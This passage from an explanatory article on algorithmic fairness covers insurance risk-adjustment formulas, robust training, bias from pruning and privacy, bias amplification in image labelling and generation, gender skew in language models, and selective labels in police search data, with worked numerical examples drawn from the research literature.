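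Squaring also gives enormous weight to a few extreme cases. Van de Ven and van Kleef (2024), in *A critical review of the use of R2 in risk equalization research*, point out that one person with a loss of a million euros adds as much to the variance as a million people with losses of €1,000 each. Many of the largest losses come from accidents and new illnesses that insurers can't foresee and so can't avoid by deterring particular people. In one Dutch case, adding socioeconomic characteristics to a formula eliminated the predictable profits and losses on the groups defined by those characteristics, but raised R-squared only from 0.3438 to 0.3440.

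Economists often assume that the harm from a bad incentive grows with the square of its size, which is an argument for squaring errors. Van de Ven and van Kleef reply that the relevant incentive comes from the losses an insurer can predict, whereas R-squared is calculated from actual losses, most of which may be due to chance.

An insurer that expects to lose $2,822 on a member has a reason to discourage similar people from joining. It can't reject them, but it can contract with few psychiatrists, pay mental health providers poorly or cover psychiatric drugs on worse terms. These measures also affect its current members. KFF's *How Might Changes to the ACA Marketplace Impact Enrollees* estimates that over 4.4 million of the 24.3 million people with Marketplace insurance in 2025 had at least one mental health diagnosis.

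Underpayments can be much larger for people with several conditions. Zink and Rose (2021), in *Identifying Undercompensated Groups Defined by Multiple Attributes in Risk Adjustment*, used random forests to search for groups whose costs the Marketplace formula underpredicted in each of three years. The groups they found with several chronic illnesses had average shortfalls between $10,000 and $29,600. For people with asthma, heart disease and a mental health or substance use disorder, the average shortfall was larger than the sum of the average shortfalls for the three conditions. They found no groups that were consistently underpaid under the Medicare formula.

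### Putting the group into the fit criterion

One solution is to build a goal for the group into the regression. Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, tried several ways of doing this on the records of 100,000 people. The simplest still minimizes squared error but adds the constraint that average predicted spending in the mental health and substance use group must equal the group's average actual spending. Another method adds a penalty to the squared error that grows with the group's average underpayment.

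| Method | R-squared | Average error for the group | Average error for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 12.9% | −$1,872 | +$293 |
| Penalty | 12.5% | −$232 | +$34 |
| Constraint | 12.4% | −$46 | +$4 |

The constraint removed 98% of the underpayment and lowered R-squared by half a percentage point. A small underpayment remained because the researchers tested the formula on records that weren't used to fit it. If the formula is meant to stop insurers from avoiding sick people, the reduction in underpayment outweighs the loss of fit.

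But the constraint only controls the group's average. Only 2.6% of the sample had a diagnosis in the formula's mental health or substance use categories, though 13.8% had such a disorder in their records. The regression met the constraint partly by raising the amounts for those categories, including a 180% increase for schizophrenia. Insurers may therefore still lose money on many people whose disorders fall outside the categories, while receiving too much for some others in the group.

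The results were also less impressive in simulations. In one, the researchers left an important input out of the regression and fitted it to samples of 1,000 simulated records. The constraint almost eliminated the group's average error, but R-squared fell from 10.4% to −8.8%, worse than predicting the average for everyone. The penalty was more reliable with a suitable weight, but too large a weight led to overpayment for the group and badly damaged the overall fit.

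In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) applied the constraint to race and ethnicity, using the records of 4.4 million people. Their baseline formula, modelled on the official one, predicted costs that were $691 too high for Black patients and $1,088 too high for Hispanic patients. Relative to recorded costs, insurers were already receiving too much for these groups.

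As with the health score, though, recorded costs can understate what people need. The researchers estimated how much more each group would spend if it used care the way White patients of similar age and health in the same county do. The estimates were $518 a year for Black patients and $513 for Hispanic patients. They then required the regression's average prediction for each group to exceed the baseline's by that amount. The formula did not use race as an input. It met the targets by paying more for conditions that are relatively common in these groups. R-squared fell by less than 0.1 percentage points.

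The extra money would go to insurers, who might not spend it on these patients. Reitsma and colleagues note that gaps in access to care persist in Medicare Advantage even though payments for some groups already exceed their recorded costs.

A more accurate formula could move payments in the other direction. Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, developed Franklin, a model that uses every diagnosis code, including the many that the official formula ignores. It explained 44% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, compared with 15% for the official formula, and was also more accurate for Black and Hispanic patients. But it placed 15.8% of Black patients in the lowest tenth of predicted costs, up from 10.1%, and 22.9% of Hispanic patients, up from 12.2%. If some of these patients cost little because they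 struggle to get treatment, better predictions of cost could reduce the payments meant for their care.

Using logarithms also changes what the model predicts. If half of a group of similar patients cost $1,000 and the rest $100,000, their mean cost is $50,500, but a model that minimizes squared error in the logarithm of cost predicts $10,000. This makes the model less sensitive to a few very expensive patients. Anyone using the predictions for payments must first convert them back to averages, and Shenfeld and colleagues describe a procedure for this.

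### Too few examples or too little information?

Gender Shades (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited three commercial programs that predicted a person's gender from a photograph. The highest error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Two face datasets that researchers commonly used for testing were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned, so a program could misclassify many darker-skinned women and still get a good overall score.

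The audit tested the programs from the outside, so it could not establish why they failed. Later events suggest that a shortage of examples was at least part of the reason. IBM responded partly by building a new dataset with images from Bollywood films, and Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* reports that models trained on better data give better results on darker faces. Collecting such data can cause new problems. Google allegedly sent contractors to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in exchange for $5 gift cards.

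More data helps when the training data includes too few members of a group to estimate the pattern well. If outcomes within each group have a standard deviation of 10, an average calculated from n records will typically be off by about 10/√n. That is 0.1 for a group with 10,000 records and 1 for a group with 100. Adding 9,900 records to the smaller group would reduce its typical error to 0.1 as well.

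More records won't help if the inputs are less informative about one group. For example, 90% of people who test positive for a disease might be ill in group A, but only 60% in group B. A model that predicts illness after every positive result will then be wrong for 10% of these people in group A and 40% in group B, however many records it is trained on. Rose and McGuire cite an earlier finding that 80% of people with mental health or substance use disorders had no diagnosis that the Marketplace formula counted as one of these disorders. Identifying them requires better inputs, because a larger sample would only contain more people the formula misses.

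The model may also be too simple. In the example with outcomes of 10 and 20, a million records in the same proportions would still give a prediction of 11. If the developers collected enough extra records to make the groups equal in size, the prediction would rise to 15, which would reduce the minority's error but increase the majority's. A model that could predict a different value for each group would have no error for either.

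Developers can get some idea of which problem they have by training the model on larger and larger samples and measuring each group's error on held-out records. If a group's error is still falling, more data will probably help. If it has levelled off, they should look for better inputs or a more flexible model.

### When badly served users leave

A small group can also become smaller because the model serves it badly. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) consider services such as speech recognition, where companies retrain the model on data from current users. People whose accents the software often misunderstands are more likely to stop using it, so the next version is trained on fewer recordings of those accents.

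In their model, the number of users in a group changes from one round to the next as follows:

next users = current users × share who stay + new users

The share of each group that stays falls as the group's average error, or loss, rises. Suppose one group's outcome is −1 and another's is 1, and the service predicts a single number for everyone that minimizes squared error. If the groups are equal in size, it predicts 0 and both have a loss of 1. These equal losses look fair, but they may not last.

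Suppose that in every round a share e^(−loss) of each group stays and 1,000 new users join each group. The group sizes are steady at about 1,582 users each. If chance leaves the first group with 1,682 users and the second with 1,482, the prediction moves to −0.063, so the first group's loss falls to 0.88 and the second's rises to 1.13. About 42% of the first group then stay, but only 32% of the second. After the new users arrive, the groups have about 1,699 and 1,479 members, so the gap has grown from 200 to about 220. It keeps growing in later rounds until the service predicts almost exactly −1 and serves the first group nearly perfectly.

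With absolute error, the prediction jumps to −1 as soon as the first group has one more member than the second. Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classification task in which two groups began with equal numbers of users and similar accuracy. After 500 rounds of retraining, the model had almost no users left from one group.

These results depend on how strongly people react to errors. If few users leave, or if they leave for reasons unrelated to the errors, the fair situation can be stable. The argument also applies only where people can leave. A defendant can't opt out of a risk score, although a health insurer may try to make costly members go elsewhere.

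### Training for the worst case

If a company knew which group each user belonged to, it could train the model to minimize the loss of the worst-off group. Online services often don't have this information, so Hashimoto and colleagues use a method called distributionally robust optimization, which protects any sufficiently large group without needing to know who is in it. The company proceeds as follows:

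1. It chooses the smallest share of users that it wants to protect, written α. For example, α might be one tenth.
2. It considers all the ways of giving some records more weight and others less, up to a limit that depends on α. The limit is loose enough to include putting all the weight on any group with at least that share of users, so the worst loss under these weightings is at least as high as the loss of any such group.
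3. It trains the model to make this worst loss as small as possible. In practice, this means choosing a cutoff η, ignoring every loss below it and minimizing the average of (loss − η)² over the losses above it.
4. It repeats this for different cutoffs and keeps the one with the lowest value of C × √(average of the squared excesses) + η, where C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1).
5. It does the same each time it retrains the model on new user data.

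The example with outcomes of 10 and 20 shows the effect of the cutoff. The loss here is the absolute error. With η = 0, the method minimizes ordinary squared error and predicts 11. With η = 3, it ignores errors smaller than 3, and the best prediction solves 0.9(θ − 13) = 0.1(17 − θ), which gives 13.4. The prediction rises to 14.2 with η = 4 and to 15 with η = 5. For α = 0.1, the fourth step selects η = 5, so the company finds the prediction that makes the worst-off group's loss as small as possible without knowing that there are two groups.

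In the simulated classification task, ordinary training became unstable, and its accuracy on the minority fell rapidly in most runs after about 300 rounds. The robust method kept accuracy at around 80%.

The researchers also tested autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English. Crowd workers retyped tweets using one of the systems, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change. Robust training raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%, with slightly worse results for Standard American English. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the workers were copying assigned tweets rather than writing in their own dialect. Their comments suggest that they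 particularly liked having slang completed.

Robust training can improve accuracy for the minority but reduce it for the majority. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, generated artificial data in which 80% of people belonged to one group and 20% to another, and people changed their characteristics in response to the model. In one setting, repeated ordinary training gave 90% accuracy for the majority and 54% for the minority. Robust training gave 71% and 66%, and overall accuracy fell from 84% to 70%. A straight line could separate the two outcomes perfectly within each group, but the model had to use the same line for both. Robust training made the groups' error rates more similar, but a model with a separate line for each group could have avoided most of the errors.

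The method also can't distinguish a badly served minority from faulty records, since both produce large losses. Someone who deliberately submits bad data could therefore greatly influence the model. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their approach unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or university admissions, because the people it gives extra weight to may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination. Developers who know the groups can use other fairness constraints.

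### The same data, a different model

Hooker argues that bias is not only a data problem. Experiments on compression, training length and privacy support this argument, although the harm does not always fall on the smaller group.

Companies compress models so that they run faster or fit on a phone. One method, pruning, removes most of a network's internal weights. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to recognize whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Removing 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. This table shows the error rates before and after pruning.

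| Group | All errors | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.4% → 3.0% | 0.9% → 1.4% | 62.7% → 67.9% |
| Women | 7.2% → 8.9% | 4.1% → 4.4% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| Younger people | 5.2% → 6.2% | 2.6% → 2.7% | 21.4% → 28.6% |
| Older people | 5.7% → 7.8% | 3.2% → 4.3% | 24.5% → 33.1% |

The researchers emphasize that the false positive rate rose by 50% for men and 6% for women. They link this to the training images, of which only 0.85% showed blond men and 14% showed blond women. But the men's rate was very low to begin with and remained well below the women's. The false negative rate rose more for women, by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for men. Whether pruning was worse for men or women therefore depends on the measure. The results for age are clearer, because older people did worse on all three measures and the gap in total errors grew from about 0.6 to 1.5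 points.

Another way to compress a model is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, notes that quantization affects individual classes much less than pruning does, so a company can sometimes avoid the problem by quantizing a model instead of pruning it.

Training length affects how well a network fits a minority group, because the network learns by reducing its average error, and the majority contributes most of that error. Suppose the majority is nine times as large as the minority, and each training step removes 45% of the majority's remaining error but only 5% of the minority's. After ten steps, the majority has 0.3% of its original error left and the minority has 60%. After a hundred steps, the minority also has less than 1% left. Developers often stop training when overall accuracy stops improving, which may be too early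 for the minority.

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found this pattern in a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Average accuracy stopped improving after about five passes through the data, but accuracy on the rare examples that broke the usual patterns kept improving until about the tenth. These examples were sentences, not groups of people, but *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from mathematical analysis and experiments. It recommends longer training and larger networks for data with a majority and a minority.

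Privacy protection can have a much larger effect. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence the finished model. The usual method calculates a gradient for each record, which is the direction and size of the change to the model that would reduce the error on that record. It then clips long gradients to a maximum length and adds random noise.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this on handwritten digits after reducing the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. Without privacy protection, the network recognized 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s, which were still common. With privacy protection, it recognized 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s.

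At first, the average gradient for the 8s had a length of 12, while those for the common digits were below 3. Clipping to a maximum length of 1 would leave a gradient of length 3 with a third of its effect and one of length 12 with only a twelfth. Noise also harms a rare digit more, because a batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s to average it out. Clipping without noise reduced accuracy on the 8s only to 93%, so most of the lost accuracy came from combining clipping with noise.

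The smallest group does not always lose the most accuracy. In the same study's experiment with wildlife photographs, reptiles were relatively rare, but the private model still recognized them well. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) describes a case where privacy protection reduced accuracy more for men than for women, although the ordinary model had been less accurate for women. A mathematical analysis, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), attributes such gaps to clipping, the number of examples, and differences in how strong each group's distinguishing features are.

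Hooker argues that changing a model's design to reduce bias can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data. That is plausible for pruning and for training that stops too early. It is harder for models trained with a privacy guarantee, because each additional pass through the data weakens the guarantee. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also point out that developers can't simply give a rare group's records extra weight, since the calculation behind the guarantee assumes a limit on each record's influence.

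## Can a model be more skewed than the data it learned from?

A model that learns from skewed records usually reproduces the skew. Sometimes its outputs are more skewed than the records, which researchers call bias amplification. When the model only reproduces the skew, a developer has to look at the data to find the cause. The extra skew in amplification comes from training or from the way the model chooses its outputs, and it can be easy to remove.

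### Faithful copies

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector. They used existing embeddings with 300 numbers per word, based on 840 billion words from the web. A program calculates the vectors from the words that occur near each other in text, so words that appear in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures this similarity and is 1 if they point the same way.

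For each occupation, the researchers calculated its average similarity to eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", and to eight male words, such as "he" and "son". The score for an occupation w was

s(w) = [average cos(w, female words) − average cos(w, male words)] / standard deviation of all 16 cosines.

If "nurse" had average similarities of 0.45 and 0.25, and the standard deviation was 0.125, its score would be 1.6. Across 50 occupations, these scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job in 2015 American labour statistics, so the embeddings captured the differences between occupations very well. But the scores are not percentages, so this test can't show whether the embeddings exaggerate those differences.

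In the same embeddings, names common among White Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans were. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue that an algorithm can't separate this kind of association from a useful one, because people recognize prejudice only by its harmful consequences.

### How rewarding correct answers exaggerates a majority

Suppose two thirds of the cooking images in a dataset show women, and the images give no clue to the cook's gender. A model that always answers "woman" is right 67% of the time. A model that answers "woman" for a random two thirds of the images and "man" for the rest is right only (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9 of the time, or 56%. If the fit criterion is the share of correct answers, training will favour the first model, which turns a two-thirds skew into a total one. (The median ignored a minority in the same way in the earlier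 example with outcomes of 10 and 20.)

Most real images contain some clues to gender. Suppose a dataset has images of 60 women and 30 men cooking, and gender is obvious in half of each group's images. A model that labels these correctly and answers "woman" for the rest will label 75 people as women and 15 as men. It is right 83% of the time, but the share of men falls from 33% in the data to 17% in the model's labels.

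The model's probabilities can still be accurate. If the model gives each of the 90 unclear images a two-thirds probability of showing a woman, the probabilities add up to 60 women and 30 men, as in the data. The exaggeration appears only when the system replaces each probability with the most likely label.

### Amplification in image labelling

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured amplification in two tasks. In the first, a model named the activity in a picture and who was doing it, using about 60,000 images of 212 activities from the imSitu dataset. In the second, a model labelled 66 kinds of object and the gender of the people in MS-COCO images. Both models scored combinations of labels, so a frying pan could influence the gender label when the person was hard to see.

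Men made up 33% of the people cooking in the imSitu training data but only 16% in the model's predictions for new images, so the gap between women and men grew from about 33 percentage points to 68. On average, the share of the majority gender rose by 5.0 points for activities and 3.6 points for objects, though only 46% of activities and 66% of objects showed any increase. The average increase was larger, at 7.2 points, for activities in which one gender had more than 70% of the training images.

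The researchers then required the share of men in the predictions for each activity or object to stay within five points of the share in the training data. They called these rules corpus-level constraints, because checking them requires a whole collection of images. The procedure works as follows:

1. The model gives every image its highest-scoring combination of labels.
2. The program counts how many men and women the model has reported for each activity.
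3. If the share of men is outside the permitted range, the program adjusts the scores to make the overrepresented gender slightly less likely for that activity.
4. It labels the images again and repeats the process until the shares comply or it has completed 100 rounds.

| | Average amplification | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Activities, before | 4.2 points | 24.14% |
| Activities, after | 2.5 points | 24.01% |
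| Objects, before | 4.0 points | 45.40% |
| Objects, after | 2.1 points | 45.38% |

On held-out test images, the constraints reduced amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of performance, which was measured differently for the two tasks. Performance hardly changed because the adjustment mainly relabels images for which the model gave competing labels nearly equal scores. But the share of men in cooking images rose only from 16% to 20%, and 102 of the 212 activities still broke the constraint. Even if the adjustment had fully succeeded, the predictions would have been as skewed as the training data.

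### Was the measure right?

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found several faults in this measure of amplification. The measure treats an object as associated with men if they appear in more than half of its images. Men make up about 71% of the people in MS-COCO, so they can pass this test even for objects that appear disproportionately with women. For example, men appear in 56% of the oven images, so the measure associates ovens with men. The model exaggerated the link between women and ovens, lowering the share of men in its predictions for oven images by 10 points, and the measure counted this as a *reduction* in bias.

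The measure also combines errors in predicting objects with errors in predicting gender. Among images labelled as containing a keyboard, the share of men rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The increase came from the predicted gender labels. The model predicted too many men in pictures of keyboards but too few keyboards in pictures of men, so a better keyboard detector would not have fixed it. Wang and Russakovsky propose measuring the two kinds of error separately. They also point out that a developer who doesn't need gender labels can eliminate one kind by not predicting gender.

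Their simplest experiment suggests that the constraints may be unnecessary. The object model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true share was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky changed the threshold for the label "man" until the two shares matched on a separate set of images. By Zhao and colleagues' own measure, average amplification fell from 4.0 points to 0.1, compared with 2.1 under the constraints. Much of the amplification in this task therefore came from the final step of turning scores into labels.

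Training still affects how much a model amplifies bias. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found in controlled experiments that amplification varied with a model's capacity, its overconfidence and the amount of training data, and could change greatly during training. It occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognize than the thing the model had to predict. This fits the cooking example in reverse, with the model using the easily recognized group to guess the thing that is harder to recognize.

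Measuring whether a model is more skewed than its data is still difficult. *DPA* (2024) compares several later measures and concludes that none of them could tell increases from decreases in each direction when the dataset was balanced.

### Comparing generated images with their training data

An image generator produces a picture from a written prompt. If 10% of the engineers in its pictures are women, compared with 25% in its training images, it seems to have amplified the skew. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, argue that this comparison can be misleading. They studied Stable Diffusion, whose training images and captions were public, using 500 images for each combination of 62 occupations and four prompts.

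People often mention gender in a caption when it is unexpected. In the training data, captions mentioned gender for 68% of the images of female mechanics, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The prompts in the experiment never mentioned gender. Among the training images of engineers whose captions had no gender words, 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated images.

The table shows how the average amplification changed as they made the comparison fairer.

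| Training captions used for comparison | Amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 points |
| The captions themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 points |

The last figure is partly due to the test, because a caption that mentions a woman specifies the gender to draw. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05 points. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing different kinds of text, though a small amount remained.

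This finding helps developers decide whether to rewrite captions or change the model. It doesn't help someone who types "an engineer" and gets mostly men, for whom the more relevant comparison is with the workforce. The gender balance in a generator's images can be far from the workforce's even if the generator reproduces its training data perfectly.

### Do generated images match the workforce?

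*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial image generators in July and August 2025, using 75 gender-neutral prompts to obtain 965 images. In stereotypically male jobs, 93.0% of the images showed men, while men hold 81.1% of those jobs in the United States. In jobs without a strong stereotype, the figures were 68.3% and 49.8%, and in stereotypically female jobs they were 22.5% and 17.0%. Contreras describes the last result as amplification too, but those images showed slightly more men than the workforce has, so the generators overrepresented men in all three kinds of job.

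The results varied a lot between generators. Runway's Gen-4 showed men in 96% of images for male-typed jobs and 4% for female-typed ones. For Amazon's Nova Canvas, the figures were 64% and 37.5%, so it showed a weaker stereotype than the real workforce. Each of these percentages comes from only 24 or 25 images. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the tool used in the test.

A Finnish comparison, *The Digital Mirror* (2025), found an even larger difference between two generators. This table gives the share of images that showed women.

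| Women's share of the occupation in Finland | Ideogram | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| 60–90% | 64.8% | 8.9% |
| 40–60% | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| 10–40% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Under 10% | 7.6% | 1.8% |

Ideogram stayed within the real range in every row. DALL·E 3 showed almost no women in gender-balanced occupations and showed mostly men in occupations where most workers are women.

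Newer versions of a model are not always closer to reality. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. Compared with American labour data, the images underrepresented women by an average of 27.1 percentage points in version 1.5, 27.6 in 2.1, 31.2 in SDXL and 20.4 in SD 3 Medium. Women are 82% of social workers but only 22% of those drawn by version 2.1. SD 3 Medium corrected much of this gap, but drew 98% of pilots as men, up from 80–88% in earlier versions. Gupta and Brown checked their automatic gender classifier on only 50 images, so small differences are unreliable, but the classifier would have to be wrong very often to explain the 60-point gap for social workers.

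### How sampling settings narrow the output

An image generator of this type starts with random noise and removes it step by step. At each step it makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, then exaggerates the difference between them. The user can control this with a setting called the guidance scale, w. Higher values produce sharper images that match the prompt more closely, but *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) explains that they also concentrate the output on the most common kinds of image. In theory, the probability of an image x becomes

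p(x) × p(prompt | x)^w,

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of men and women without a prompt, and the word "engineer" is four times as likely to go with an image of a man as with one of a woman. With w = 1, the odds are 4 to 1 and 80% of the engineers are men. With w = 2, the odds are 16 to 1 and 94% are men. With w = 3, 98% are men. A user who raises w to get a closer match to the prompt also raises the share of men, even though the prompt doesn't mention gender.

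*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared low and high guidance settings for 25 occupations and four prompt templates. In the generator FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the real-world majority's share in 96.2% of cases for male-majority occupations but only 39.6% for female-majority ones. In SD 3, the two figures were much closer, at 75.0% and 70.8%.

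They trace this asymmetry to the prediction without a prompt, which leans toward women. If a generator draws 61% women without a prompt and 55% for a certain job, the job's name has made men more likely. Guidance exaggerates that change. By the formula above, the share of women would fall to 49% with w = 2 and 31% with w = 5, even though women were the majority before guidance. Kim and colleagues reduced the effect by adjusting the blank prompt for each occupation. On FLUX.2, this cut the average variation in the share of women across guidance scales from 15.9 points to 8.4, with similar image quality.

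Language models have a comparable setting called temperature. A model gives each possible next word a probability, and a temperature of T raises these probabilities to the power 1/T before rescaling them to sum to 1. If "she" has a probability of two thirds and "he" one third, a temperature of 0.5 turns odds of 2 to 1 into 4 to 1, so "she" appears 80% of the time. At temperatures near zero, the model always picks the most likely word, as the image labeller did.

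### Language models that overrepresent women

Recent language models often overrepresent women relative to the workforce, the opposite of image generators. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write story openings about characters in 106 occupations, 75 for each occupation, and inferred the characters' gender from their names. The average share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points below their share of American workers, depending on the model. The models made women the majority in some occupations that are balanced or lean slightly male, such as lawyers.

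The order of the occupations was still stereotypical. For all ten models, the ranking from most female to most male agreed better with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems than with labour statistics. The difference was sometimes small. GPT-4o's ranking, for example, scored 0.57 against the ratings and 0.54 against the statistics, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the extra women come from the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Part of this later training is preference training, which rewards answers that people rate highly and usually penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the standard mathematical version, a fixed reward for female characters multiplies the odds that a character is a woman by the same factor in every occupation. If the factor were 12, an occupation with 90% male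 characters would end up with 43%, and one with 30% would end up with 3%. Both occupations shift toward women but stay in the same order, which is the pattern in the stories.

The direct evidence for this explanation is weak. Chen and colleagues compared the newer models with GPT-2 XL, an older model without preference training, and found that 82% of its main characters were men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size and training text. A better test would compare the same model before and after preference training.

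Results for gender also vary between tests, and small gender differences can occur alongside larger ethnic ones. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found gender differences of only about 2% in stories about different occupations, but ethnic disparities of more than 10%. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), four language models invented workers in 41 occupations. Compared with the American workforce, White workers were underrepresented by 31 points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 and Asian workers by 12. The overrepresentation of Hispanic workers also exaggerated a stereotype, since the Hispanic share of housekeepers was about 48 points too high.

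*Neutrality Bites* (2026), a paper on animal stories, cites an earlier finding that leading models often left a character's gender unstated. A count of men and women would miss these characters.

Developers can also use preference training to make outputs more varied. *PopAlign* (2024) applies it to groups of images instead of single ones, so the training can reward a balanced set. Stronger guidance increased the demographic skew in ordinary SDXL but had little effect on it after this training. A heavier penalty for departing from the original model preserved image quality better but left more of the skew.

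## Does a model trained on biased decisions inherit the bias?

Many training records exist only because of an earlier decision. A police force learns whether a pedestrian was carrying contraband only if an officer searches that person, and a bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. A model trained on the records of prejudiced officers or loan managers does not always inherit their prejudice, despite the common phrase "bias in, bias out". *Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that the result depends on what the model predicts and whose records it learns from, and that the bias reverses in one common case.

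### Three models from the same searches

Suppose groups A and B are identical. In each group, half the people have a 10% chance of carrying contraband and half have a 30% chance, so the overall rate is 20%. Officers can tell the halves apart, perhaps from how people behave, but the records don't show which half a person is in. Because the officers are prejudiced against group B, they search everyone in it but only the riskier half of group A. A developer who knows only each person's group could use the records in three ways.

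| What the model predicts | Records used | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds contraband | People searched | 30% | 20% |
| Whether officers search the person | Everyone | 50% | 100% |
| Whether officers search the person and find contraband | Everyone | 15% | 20% |

The model trained on search results rates group A as riskier, although the officers were prejudiced against group B. They searched only suspicious people in group A, so the records make that group look riskier than it is. They searched everyone in group B, so the records give the correct figure of 20%.

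The model trained on search decisions inherits the bias because it reproduces the officers' decisions. The last model also inherits it, because it counts unsearched people as innocent and so leaves out any contraband carried by the safer half of group A.

The usual check on held-out records would not reveal the reversal. Held-out searches find contraband 30% of the time in group A and 20% of the time in group B, so the model trained on search results looks perfectly calibrated. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) warns that testing a model only on the selected cases can be highly misleading, particularly about fairness. Some lenders try to avoid this problem by estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved, which is called reject inference.

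### Why prejudice can lower a group's score

In Rambachan and Roth's model, an officer estimates the chance that a person is carrying contraband and searches them if the estimate reaches c for a white person or c − τ for a Black person, where τ measures the officer's prejudice. In the example above, the thresholds might be 20% for group A and 5% for group B.

A model trained on search results learns the average chance of a find among people above the bar for being searched. More prejudice against Black people lowers the bar for them, which adds people with a lower chance than anyone already searched, so their scores fall or stay the same. Scores for white people don't change. A model trained on search decisions gives Black people the same or higher scores as prejudice increases, because a lower bar means more searches. So does the model that counts unsearched people as innocent, because extra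 searches can only add finds.

The same reasoning applies to hiring, although prejudice there reduces the number of records about the group instead of increasing it. Suppose that, among both men and women, 80% of the stronger half of applicants and 40% of the weaker half would do well in a job. A prejudiced manager hires all the men but only the stronger women. A model trained on employees' performance will predict an 80% success rate for women and 60% for men. If the manager had instead set a lower standard for women than for men, to help them, the model would have scored women below men.

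A reversed bias is still an error. In the search example, group A's score is ten points too high, and officers who relied on it would search too many people in that group. Rambachan and Roth claim only that such a model treats Black people more favourably than one trained on the searches of less prejudiced officers, not that it is fair.

### What the reversal depends on

The officers must know something that is not in the records. If the records included which half each person belonged to, the model would predict 30% for the riskier half of each group and 10% for the safer half of group B. It would have no records for the safer half of group A, but the officers' prejudice would no longer distort its other predictions.

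Rambachan and Roth also assume that officers record the results of searches honestly. If officers instead plant contraband on one in eight of the innocent people in group B, that group's score rises to 20% + 80% × 1/8 = 30%, the same as group A's. If they plant it on more than one in eight, the model is again biased against group B. Officers who ignored contraband found on members of group A would also shift the model against group B, by lowering group A's score. Both are forms of label bias, an error in the target itself, which here can cancel or outweigh the effect of selection.

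Random mistakes in the officers' judgement don't overturn the result if they meet a mild mathematical condition. But Rambachan and Roth caution that discrimination based on stereotypes, or on less accurate judgements about one group, may have different effects from a lower threshold.

Leaving race out of the model's inputs makes the effect harder to predict. Nothing changes if the other inputs reveal race perfectly, but if they reveal it only partly, the extra Black people that prejudiced officers search may look more like typical white pedestrians in the records. Their low rate of contraband would then reduce white people's scores more than Black people's.

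Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on data from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which recorded over 4 million stops and more than 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They kept only the searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as information that the officer had but a later model would not have.

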